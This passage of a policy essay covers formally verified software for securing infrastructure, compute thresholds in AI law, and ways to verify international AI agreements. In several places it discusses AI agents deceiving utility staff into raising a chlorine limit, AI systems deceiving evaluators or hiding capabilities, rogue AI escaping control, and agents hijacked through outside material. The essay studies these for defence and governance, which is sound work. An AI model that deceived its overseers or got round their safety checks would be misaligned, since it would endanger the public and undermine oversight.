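Larger projects show a similar division of labour. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language he used, reports that they produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, and that he would have expected the job to take five or six months. Claude handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise found that Claude can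 complete many difficult steps but needs an expert to manage the project.

Some companies claim far larger savings. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports two person-days of work instead of nearly three person-years, but the task was to translate a textbook from one proof language into another. In September 2026 an Anthropic system formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* values the computation at $300,000 at list prices. No one can describe the safe operation of a water system as briefly as Fermat's theorem, which takes one line to state.

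The most relevant result for security is Tobias Philipp's, which Vaughan (2026) describes in *The Prover Is the Judge*. Under human supervision, an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and secure internet connections. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, and the supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. But the proofs missed several critical defects.

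AI has removed much of the work of finding proofs, and deciding what to prove is becoming the bottleneck. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

### ARIA's firewall

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure connections between two points over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to run these connections over dedicated wires, but many of the connections now use the internet. A firewall is a good choice because it is small compared with what it protects. Engineers can put one in front of a twenty-year-old pump controller that nobody could verify, and prove that the firewall discards bad messages, as the HACMS quadcopter did.

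ARIA now has a funding call for teams to build security-critical software for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, far shorter than HACMS's 18-month phases, and a separate red team attacks each system they produce. This should expose bad specifications early, because the attackers don't have to accept the builders' idea of what matters. But ARIA expects to make only a few awards through this call, and the programme ends in 2027. Even if it succeeds, grid operators and water companies would have to install what it produces.

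### The attackers of 2026

AI has also made attacks easier. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. After the Hugging Face incident, infrastructure operators also have to prepare for attacks that no person or government intended and that no threat of punishment would have prevented.

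Proving that software has no flaws of a given kind protects it against AI attacks better than finding and fixing flaws one by one. Suppose a program has 50 hidden flaws of that kind and its owners use AI to find and fix 45 of them. An attacker with equally good AI needs to find only one of the remaining five. If the owners instead prove that the program has no such flaws, attackers can't find any, no matter how many AI agents search for them.

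But the attackers can then target the assumptions, and HACMS is a weak guide to how those attacks would go. A thousand agents working for six weeks would put in about 115 years of effort, much of it perhaps on the hardware that DARPA assumed to be correct. Attackers could also get in through the defenders' own AI. According to ekr, nobody knows how to make an AI agent completely secure if it reads material from outside. A company that uses such an agent to answer emails can run it on a verified kernel, which limits what the agent can access, but the kernel can't stop it from misusing that access.

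### What would change at a water utility?

Ammann lists water operations among the possible applications of ARIA's tools. A hypothetical water utility has a billing office, a control room, twenty pumping stations and a treatment works that adds chlorine. The control room sends its commands over the internet. Engineers install a verified gateway in front of each station and run the control room's computers on seL4. At the treatment works, they add a small verified program that prevents anyone from exceeding a maximum dose of chlorine.

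The utility is now much harder to attack remotely. An agent can no longer exploit a memory error in a gateway or operate a pump by sending forged commands without credentials. If it takes over the billing system, it may steal customers' addresses, but it can't get from there into the pump controls. These protections last as long as the assumptions hold, however capable the attacker is.

The old equipment remains behind the gateways, and a contractor who plugs in an infected laptop at a pumping station bypasses them altogether. Verifying the old controllers would be difficult. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to prove existing code correct, because it is easier to write the code and the proof together. For some old programming languages, the tools hardly exist. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a 1990s attempt at COBOL, a language from 1959, whose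 developers put its coverage at only 40 per cent of the language. According to the same article, the multi-core version of seL4, which the control room might want to use, has no proof.

The specification for the chlorine could also be wrong. Suppose the engineers set the maximum dose at 10 kilograms an hour. By day, when five million litres an hour pass through the works, this gives 2 milligrams per litre. At night the flow drops to one million litres an hour, and the same dose gives 10 milligrams per litre. The program does what its proof guarantees, but the chlorine concentration is five times what the engineers intended. They should have limited the concentration instead. But the program would then depend on a flow meter, and if the meter fails, the program can make the wrong decision while still meeting its specification.

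An attacker with stolen credentials can get past the gateways, because a gateway can check only that a command carries a valid key. The chlorine limit would still protect people, since it applies to everyone, like the limit on the helicopter's flight zone. That probably makes it the most useful thing the utility could verify. Engineers can write such limits for a few dangerous quantities, but an attacker could still cause trouble within them, for example by turning off the pumps.

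An agent might also persuade an employee to raise the limit. The utility could require two people to approve any change. If the agent can deceive each of them one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, it deceives both one time in a hundred. But if a story that deceives the first person has an even chance of deceiving the second, it deceives both one time in twenty. The rule also slows staff down in an emergency, when they may need to change the settings quickly.

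### RAND on superhuman attackers

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, their summary of a RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater think defences like these might hold even against a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey physics and mathematics. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that anyone can build a perfect defence.

Their example is an AI that tries to read a message between two people. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the defenders add protections, such as taking the keys offline and shielding the equipment. The last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which the two people use once and destroy. For every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same coded text, so the text reveals only the message's length, no matter how much intelligence or computing power the AI has.

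Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that an AI might target people instead of the software. They argue that trying to persuade people may fail or be detected, and that rules requiring several people to act together make persuasion harder. Each protection also slows the attacker, which gives defenders more time to notice it.

The one-time pad's secrecy is mathematically proven, but people still have to deliver and guard the keys. Keeping a message secret is also much easier than running a water system, because a utility has to act on its messages, let staff and contractors in, and repair pumps while they are running. The hypothesis that formally verified software can protect infrastructure is most convincing for systems that do very little and rarely change.

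*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, gives reasons to harden systems early. It describes exercises in which participants had to respond to an uprising by an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants concluded that a successful response would depend heavily on earlier preparation. They prioritised stronger infrastructure, a detailed plan, and the ability to analyse an AI or a cyberattack quickly.

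In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Shutting down parts of the internet would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't stop the AI completely. A second AI built to hunt it down is still speculative and could itself get out of control.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a strategy of resilience, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. It recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. This is sensible advice for a government that can't get an agreement, but it doesn't show that the preparations would be enough.

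### Dangers that don't need a break-in

Secure software would do little against biological weapons or large-scale persuasion. It could stop an agent from tampering with the program a DNA supplier uses to screen orders, or from taking over laboratory equipment remotely. But an agent could also advise a person who has a laboratory, without any software failing. Similarly, an agent could convince millions of voters of something false through ordinary accounts on a website that works as its designers specified.

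Economic displacement doesn't involve an attack, and neither does the gradual loss of control over the economy that Dalrymple listed as a route to catastrophe. Verified software might even speed both up, since ARIA hopes guarantees will let organisations use AI where they now consider it too risky.

Suppose a fraction s of the total risk of catastrophe depends on breaking into computers, and hardening prevents a fraction h of those catastrophes. The remaining risk, as a share of the original, is

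1 − sh.

If s is 0.4 and h is 0.8, about 68 per cent of the risk remains. Even perfect software would leave 60 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of s. It may be larger than it looks, because an agent trying to make a pathogen or influence an election might first break into computers to steal money, data or computing power.

### More time, and a less perfect restraint

Among attacks made through software, hardening could do most against the worst. Losing one town's water supply is a disaster, but the country can send help. Losing a thousand at once might be impossible to recover from, and an agent could cause that if all the utilities used the same flawed controller. If 900 of them had verified gateways, the agent would have to send someone to each of those 900 or deceive their staff one by one. It could still reach the other hundred, but hardening could keep many attacks to a scale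 that people can survive. This advantage would disappear if all 900 gateways shared a specification error or a faulty chip, which is a reason to use several designs.

Hardening also takes time, even when AI writes the proofs in days. Engineers have to find out what each old system does, agree on its limits, and install new equipment without cutting off the water. AI agents will keep getting better at attacking in the meantime. ekr judges that attackers currently have the advantage, which supports Scher and colleagues' prediction that AI attackers will arrive before the defences do. Even a short halt could give utilities time to install many of the gateways.

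Those gateways would then reduce the danger if the restraint failed. If a single hidden agent could shut down a country's power and water, inspectors would have to find every one. If agents could do only local damage, inspectors could miss a few small projects without a catastrophe, and governments might settle for a less intrusive agreement. But this applies only to attacks on software. An agent that can design a pandemic virus is just as dangerous to a country whose computers are perfectly secure, so for that danger hardening can't replace restraint and provides little extra time.

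## Can a law or treaty say which AI systems are forbidden?

Secure software offers little protection against an agent that can design a biological virus, so governments that fear such agents may have to forbid them. To do so, they would have to define which systems are forbidden. Lawmakers could define them by the amount of computing used to train them, by what they can do, or by how they are designed. They could also forbid every system that lacks a safety certificate.

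Two existing laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, define the most advanced models. Both place extra duties on the developers of those models, but neither bans the models themselves. Aguirre's plan and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues do contain prohibitions.

### Four definitions

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. The treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations has no such condition, so it applies to narrow systems too.

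A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and outsiders can compare that estimate with the chips the developer owns. California's officials must consider both advantages when they review the definition. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes about wording. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

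But the threshold is inexact, because it can be unclear which computing counts toward it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and another 4 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write its training data. The total is over California's threshold, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention the computing used to generate the data, which Aguirre's method would include.

The EU relies on measured capability and uses training compute as a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

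Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit it directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time evaluators can test the model, somebody may already have stolen it. The model may also hide what it can do, and Aguirre notes that AI systems have sometimes deceived their evaluators. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that is able to destroy humanity, and nobody could safely test for that ability. The drafters therefore add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

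Aguirre classifies systems by their design and reserves his strictest licences for those that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it carries out long tasks with little human oversight, or "can easily be made to". It has strong generality if it handles many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. In his classification, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert, and AlphaFold is expert but narrow. Developers can avoid the strictest rules by leaving out one of the properties, which gives them a reason to build safer systems. But each property is a matter of judgement, and a company can't know which rules apply until a regulator has judged all three.

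He also favours a prohibition by default. Systems that combine all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Under such a rule, the burden of proving that a system is safe falls on the developer. The rule would also cover new kinds of AI that a compute limit could miss entirely. Scher and colleagues expect any successor to today's neural networks would probably need far less computing.

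### Five hard cases

| System | Training compute | Measured capability | Aguirre's three properties | Certificate by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with tools and memory added by its user | Too little: the additions don't count | Too little if evaluators test the chatbot alone | Too much: almost any capable chatbot can easily become an agent | Too much: each new tool needs a new proof |
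| Narrow protein-design model | Too little: it needs little training | Too little in the EU, where the rule covers only general models | Too little, unless biology gets a stricter tier | Too much: harmless models can't get a proof either |
| Coding agent that runs for days | Too little: computing during use doesn't count | Too little if the tests are short | Unclear: coding may or may not count as general | Too much: most useful agents have no proof |
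| Many small models acting together | Too little: each stays under the limit | Too little if evaluators test them separately | Too little if regulators classify them separately | Too little if separate proofs are enough |
| Verified controller that calls an unverified model | Too much: the controller makes no difference | Too much if evaluators test the model alone | Unclear: the model is general, but the whole may be narrow | Too little: someone can copy the model and run it alone |

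If a company trains a chatbot with slightly less computing than California's limit, a user can turn it into an agent by giving it a web browser, a memory and permission to run programs. This requires no more training, so the system stays under the limit. The draft treaty's research controls don't cover this either, because its list of restricted methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters.

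Aguirre's definition does cover the chatbot, since someone could easily make it autonomous, but it covers nearly every other capable chatbot for the same reason. He classes GPT-4 as not autonomous. Yet within weeks of its release in 2023, hobbyists used the program AutoGPT to make it set its own tasks and work through them, though it often got stuck. Under a certificate rule, a proof about the chatbot alone wouldn't apply once it had a browser, so millions of ordinary users could break the law by connecting one.

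Generality is the wrong test for the protein model, because a model that generates only proteins might still help someone design a toxin. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only to a model that "displays significant generality", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the Commission's guidelines, as SAIG describes them, a sign of generality is that the model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, audio, images or video. A protein model doesn't meet the output condition, however much computing it used. SB 53 also requires general output. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

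A list of dangerous abilities would work better here. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains such a list, which includes expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and escape from the developer's control. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage. But the list applies only to frontier models, so it doesn't cover the protein model either.

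A coding agent can become more capable by using more computing while it works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a newer route to better performance, in addition to larger training runs. Neither law's threshold counts the computing an agent uses while it works. The agent's developer might also start from a small model trained to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers in the EU must then also count the computing used to make the large model. SB 53's definition doesn't mention distillation.

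The developer would probably call the agent narrow because it only writes software. A regulator could reply that software can run a bank or a laboratory. In Aguirre's scheme, a system that is autonomous and expert but narrow needs only registration before training, while one that is also general needs approval, so a company would have good reason to argue that its system is narrow.

If a thousand small models, each trained with just under 10²² operations, work together, their training adds up to almost 10²⁵. The treaty draft bans single training runs a tenth of that size, but it wouldn't require approval for any of these models because its limits apply to each run separately. Aguirre's cap applies to the total computing behind an output, so it would include the training of all thousand models. But if the system were ten thousand copies of one model, the cap would count their shared training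 only once. His speed cap might not restrict the copies either. By his estimate, a model needs up to 10¹⁶ operations per second to produce text at human speed, so ten thousand copies would at most just reach the cap of 10²⁰.

Certifying AI systems individually can also miss dangers that arise when they operate together. For example, two verified controllers might each safely draw 60 per cent of a power line's capacity, but overload the line if they do so at the same time. A regulator would need a proof that covers both controllers operating together.

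The case of a verified controller that calls an unverified model matters most for guaranteed-safe AI, because ARIA's gatekeeper works this way. A compute limit could ban the model even if the controller lets it only adjust a pump. A certificate rule would permit the arrangement, but someone who stole the model could run it without the controller. Requiring a proof for the controller and strict security for the model would make sense, but a government would still have to decide whether it trusts that security enough to let anyone train the model.

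Several of these problems arise because a model can be harmless by itself but dangerous as part of a larger system, or the other way round. When regulators decide whether to allow training, they can't know everything that people will later connect to the model.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose governments set a threshold at the amount of computing that a dangerous ability needs today. If better methods divide that amount by r each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor F is

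t = ln F / ln r.

The estimates of r differ enough to change the time for a hundredfold fall by several years.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Source of the rate | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Rate assumed in the treaty draft | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
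| 20 times | Forecast by a member of the MIRI Technical Governance Team | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | Highest estimate in the same analysis | 1.1 years |

Many estimates are near the threefold rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold, one of which is a guess by Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. Their estimate of progress is somewhat faster than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them.

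The forecast of 20 comes from the team that drafted the treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by one of the team's members, compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year. It expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. The older study behind the threefold rate covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, whereas the new analysis includes later training. A commenter on the paper agrees that 3 is too low but thinks the paper overstates progress, partly because developers may tune newer models to the tests and test questions may leak into the training data.

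The new analysis measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. This is the rate that matters for a threshold, because followers may soon do below the limit what the leaders first did above it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 each year, a limit that looked safe when diplomats began negotiating could be obsolete before parliaments ratified it. A treaty that also restricted research should slow the fall, though nobody knows by how much.

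Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over ten years efficiency improved about 3,360-fold for large training runs (about 2.3 times a year), but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations (about 1.35 times a year). This is only slightly reassuring, because a run of 10¹⁶ operations is a million times smaller than the smallest run the treaty draft would monitor.

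In the same study, 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from one change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. So progress may come in jumps, and a regulator who lowers the limit by a third or a half each year could suddenly be years behind.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training a system with a given ability by a factor of 3.9 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about 3.4 years, and many more people could afford it.

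### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Legislators can revise a numerical threshold, but revisions under the two existing laws would probably raise it. The European Commission must amend the EU's thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". Its Q&A on the law, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that the class is meant for the most advanced models of the time, or others with an equivalent impact. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition of a frontier model still describes models at the frontier.

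This is reasonable if the aim is to regulate the leading companies without burdening everyone else. But a ban on a dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as the ability takes less computing to achieve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for four years, a threshold that followed the leaders would rise 625-fold, from 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁸. Over the same period, a threshold that followed a fixed ability would fall 81-fold at the threefold rate, to about 10²⁴, leaving the two thresholds more than 50,000-fold apart.

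California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in SB 53 (AGORA's copy), where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need another law.

A ban wouldn't have to be tied to a fixed ability forever, because the same ability can become less dangerous. The Commission's explanation also mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models. For example, if most water companies installed verified gateways, governments might let the threshold fall more slowly, at least for attacks on software.

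### Who decides which certificates count?

Under a certificate rule, officials would have to decide what a proof must be about, but they wouldn't need to revise a number every year. Suppose a company proves that its agent can't harm anyone in a world model where the agent has no internet connection. The proof is correct and a checking program accepts it, but it no longer applies once a customer connects the agent to the internet. The company might instead use a realistic world model and prove something trivial, such as that the agent never sends more than a hundred messages an hour.

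If the law accepted any world model and specification, companies would choose the ones that made their proofs easiest. If it required a model of everything that affects safety, probably no general agent would pass, and the certificate rule would effectively be a ban. Officials would have to set a standard between these extremes, deciding, for instance, which human mistakes a model must allow for and how to estimate the chance that the model is wrong.

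They would also have to set the acceptable risk for each system, which depends on how many systems there are. If a certified system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any day, its chance of causing one in a year is less than 0.04 per cent. If a thousand systems were each at that limit and failed independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 31 per cent.

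The treaty draft already gives its technical body the similar job of keeping the list of approved training techniques. If the same body approved world models, the United States or China could keep a rival's product off the market by vetoing the product's model of human behaviour. If each country approved its own, a government could be lenient with its national champions. Publishing the models would let outsiders check for favouritism, but a detailed model of a power grid would also help anyone who wanted to attack the grid.

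Officials must also decide which AI systems need a certificate. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be so broad that it covers spellcheckers. Nobody would demand a proof for those, so the law needs another test to determine which systems require one. Aguirre uses his three properties for this, and Dalrymple and colleagues would use a threshold of risk or capability. A certificate rule therefore changes who has to prove what, but lawmakers must still choose one of these tests first.

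### Purposes and schedules in chemical-weapons law

Toxic chemicals pose a similar dual-use problem. Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

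The Convention also has three schedules, or lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Sarin is on Schedule 1, for chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which has much looser rules.

The purpose test covers poisons that nobody has listed yet. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 wasn't on the schedules, but it was already a chemical weapon because of how they meant to use it. States added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

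An AI treaty could use the same two-part approach. A compute threshold would work like a schedule, determining which projects developers must declare, and a broader test would determine what is forbidden. A system with a dangerous ability would then be illegal even if it was below the threshold. Officials could add particular abilities, such as designing toxins, to a list as evaluators learned to test for them.

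However, purpose is a poor choice for the broader test, because a company with entirely peaceful aims may still lose control of its agent. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the international ban on blinding lasers, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people and wouldn't stop anyone from making one by accident. Inspectors also can't infer purpose from quantity. A tonne of sarin is obviously not for medical research, but a single copy of a model is enough for either a hospital or an attacker, and its owner can make a thousand more in an afternoon.

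The broader test would therefore have to be based on capability. Since nobody can reliably predict capability before training, a developer could stay below the compute threshold, act in good faith and discover only after training that it had built an illegal system. The treaty would need to specify what that developer must do next, for example report the model at once and destroy every copy under supervision. It would also need to make reporting the model safer for the developer than keeping quiet.

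## Can compliance be checked?

A developer that discovers it has built an illegal model is more likely to report it if it thinks inspectors would find the model anyway. Governments also need confidence that inspectors would catch other states' violations, because few will hold back if a rival could secretly race ahead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI projects a state declares are accurately described and obey the rules, and that the state has no undeclared projects. Verified AI can help with checking declared projects but is hardly any help in ruling out undeclared ones.

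### Counting and locating the chips

Both tasks start with a list of the world's AI chips, since nobody can train a large model without them. New chips are easier to list than old ones. Chip designers rely on TSMC to manufacture them and on just three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) for the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not whether the companies and their governments would allow it.

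The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch works from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could find many more sites. But they would need nearly complete records, because an error of 1 per cent is about 200,000 chips, enough for twenty hidden clusters of 10,000.

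How much one such cluster matters depends on the limit governments choose. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, 10,000 of them would reach the treaty draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ in about 28 hours. They would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

Smugglers sometimes move 10,000 chips in a single shipment, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. One way to catch them is for a trusted server at a known location to send a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore but not in China. An operator can delay the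 reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret signing key.

Nvidia has begun to use location checks commercially. In November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of Epoch's total. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make tracking compulsory. An industry association called the bill's requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en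 privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

A location check can't show who is using a chip. Some Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips in other countries, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. If someone disconnects a chip, inspectors learn that it is missing but not where it has gone. Trust is another problem. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia says they could not, but China is unlikely to accept a treaty that relies on an American company's word.

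### Inspecting declared data centres

When a state declares a data centre, inspectors can visit it to count the chips and look for tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks, so that inspectors learn few trade secrets. Random checks can be very effective. If an operator has tampered with 1 per cent of 10,000 chips, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one of them is about

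1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access at first. Their draft would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, because inspectors can't interpret a building's power use if other machines share the supply. It also recommends keeping the chips away from military bases, where a host would worry about spying. Inspections like these need no new technology, but no international inspectorate for AI data centres exists yet.

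### Checking what a cluster is computing

Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 chips only answer customers' questions with an old model, but it is secretly training a new one. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to catch it. The chips could log their own activity. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, could record the data the chips exchange, and inspectors would compare this data with the declaration. Or sensors could measure the cluster's power use while inspectors rerun samples of the declared work elsewhere. The rerun results should match the original ones, and the declared work in total should account for the power used.

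The last method has to be precise. Ten thousand chips running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An error of 4 per cent could therefore hide 10²⁴ operations, enough to reach the treaty draft's upper limit.

A company wouldn't want a rival state to see its model or its data. Baker and colleagues suggested doing the analysis on a computer that both sides have secured, which would take in a lot of information but release little more than a verdict. They expected all three methods to remain open to cheating until researchers had done much more work. Chip logs are only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware, and a cheater might prepare data that passes a partial rerun.

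Even a perfect check for secret training could miss forbidden research. A company might truthfully declare that its cluster runs only an old model, while thousands of copies of that model work on better ways to train AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to monitor research, one of which is to examine what the models are working on. That would catch the company, but it could expose its customers' private work.

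### Searching for undeclared projects

Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but may miss one that uses less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach the treaty draft's limit in little more than a day. The treaty draft also assumes that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips now will take about 120 in four years, and those would fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous AI takes less computing, the search for hidden sites will fail before any other part of enforcement.

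Research can be even harder to find. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to detect.

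The people who work on a secret project may also reveal it. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 per cent. Governments could set up reward and asylum programmes almost immediately, but the programmes will become less useful if AI takes over most of the research and secret projects need fewer people. A state can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening anyone who talks.

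Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and looking for unusual payments for chips or researchers. But they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing its source, so other countries can't easily check an accusation.

A tip from a whistleblower or a spy is more useful if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. No state has used this right, so it is uncertain how a powerful state would respond to an inspection it didn't want.

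### Checking a rival's certificate

In the first ARIA thesis, Dalrymple described a "global assurance mechanism", in which rivals would check one another's certificates proving that their AI systems comply with international norms. Privately owned patents and licences would hinder this, which is partly why he wanted ARIA's tools to be open source.

A small example shows why the inspector needn't trust whoever produced the certificate. Suppose a Chinese company's AI controls the water level in a reservoir, and an American inspector wants to know that the level will never exceed 10 metres. The level starts at 5 metres. In the world model, a level of x metres becomes at most 0.9x + 0.8 metres a minute later. The company offers the number 8 as its certificate, and the inspector checks three things:

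1. The starting level, 5, is no higher than 8.
2. Every dangerous level is higher than 8.
3. If the level is at most 8 now, it will be at most 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 = 8 a minute later.

So the level can never rise above 8 metres in the model, however long the controller runs. If the company had offered 7 instead, the third check would have failed, because 0.9 × 7 + 0.8 is 7.1. The checks work the same way whether the company found the number through research or a lucky guess. For a real controller, the certificate would be a complicated function, called a barrier certificate, rather than a single number.

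Some weaker certificates depend on random samples, which a company could redraw until it got a result it liked. Dalrymple would have the inspector check that the random numbers came from a public source that anyone can verify.

### Keeping the system secret

To make these checks, the inspector has to know how the controller behaves, which the company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem by convincing the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

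Suppose the company wants to prove that it has coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, without revealing the colouring. It randomly swaps the colours (all the red countries might become blue), then covers every country. The inspector chooses one border and uncovers the countries on either side. If their colours differ, the company swaps the colours again and they repeat the test. The inspector sees only two different random colours each time and so learns nothing about the colouring. But if even one of the map's 100 borders is wrong, the company's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

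Mathematicians can turn the claim that a secret controller has a valid certificate into a very large puzzle of this kind, though practical systems use faster methods. In the second ARIA thesis, Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs among existing techniques that could help, but says researchers still have to adapt them to the scale of the problem.

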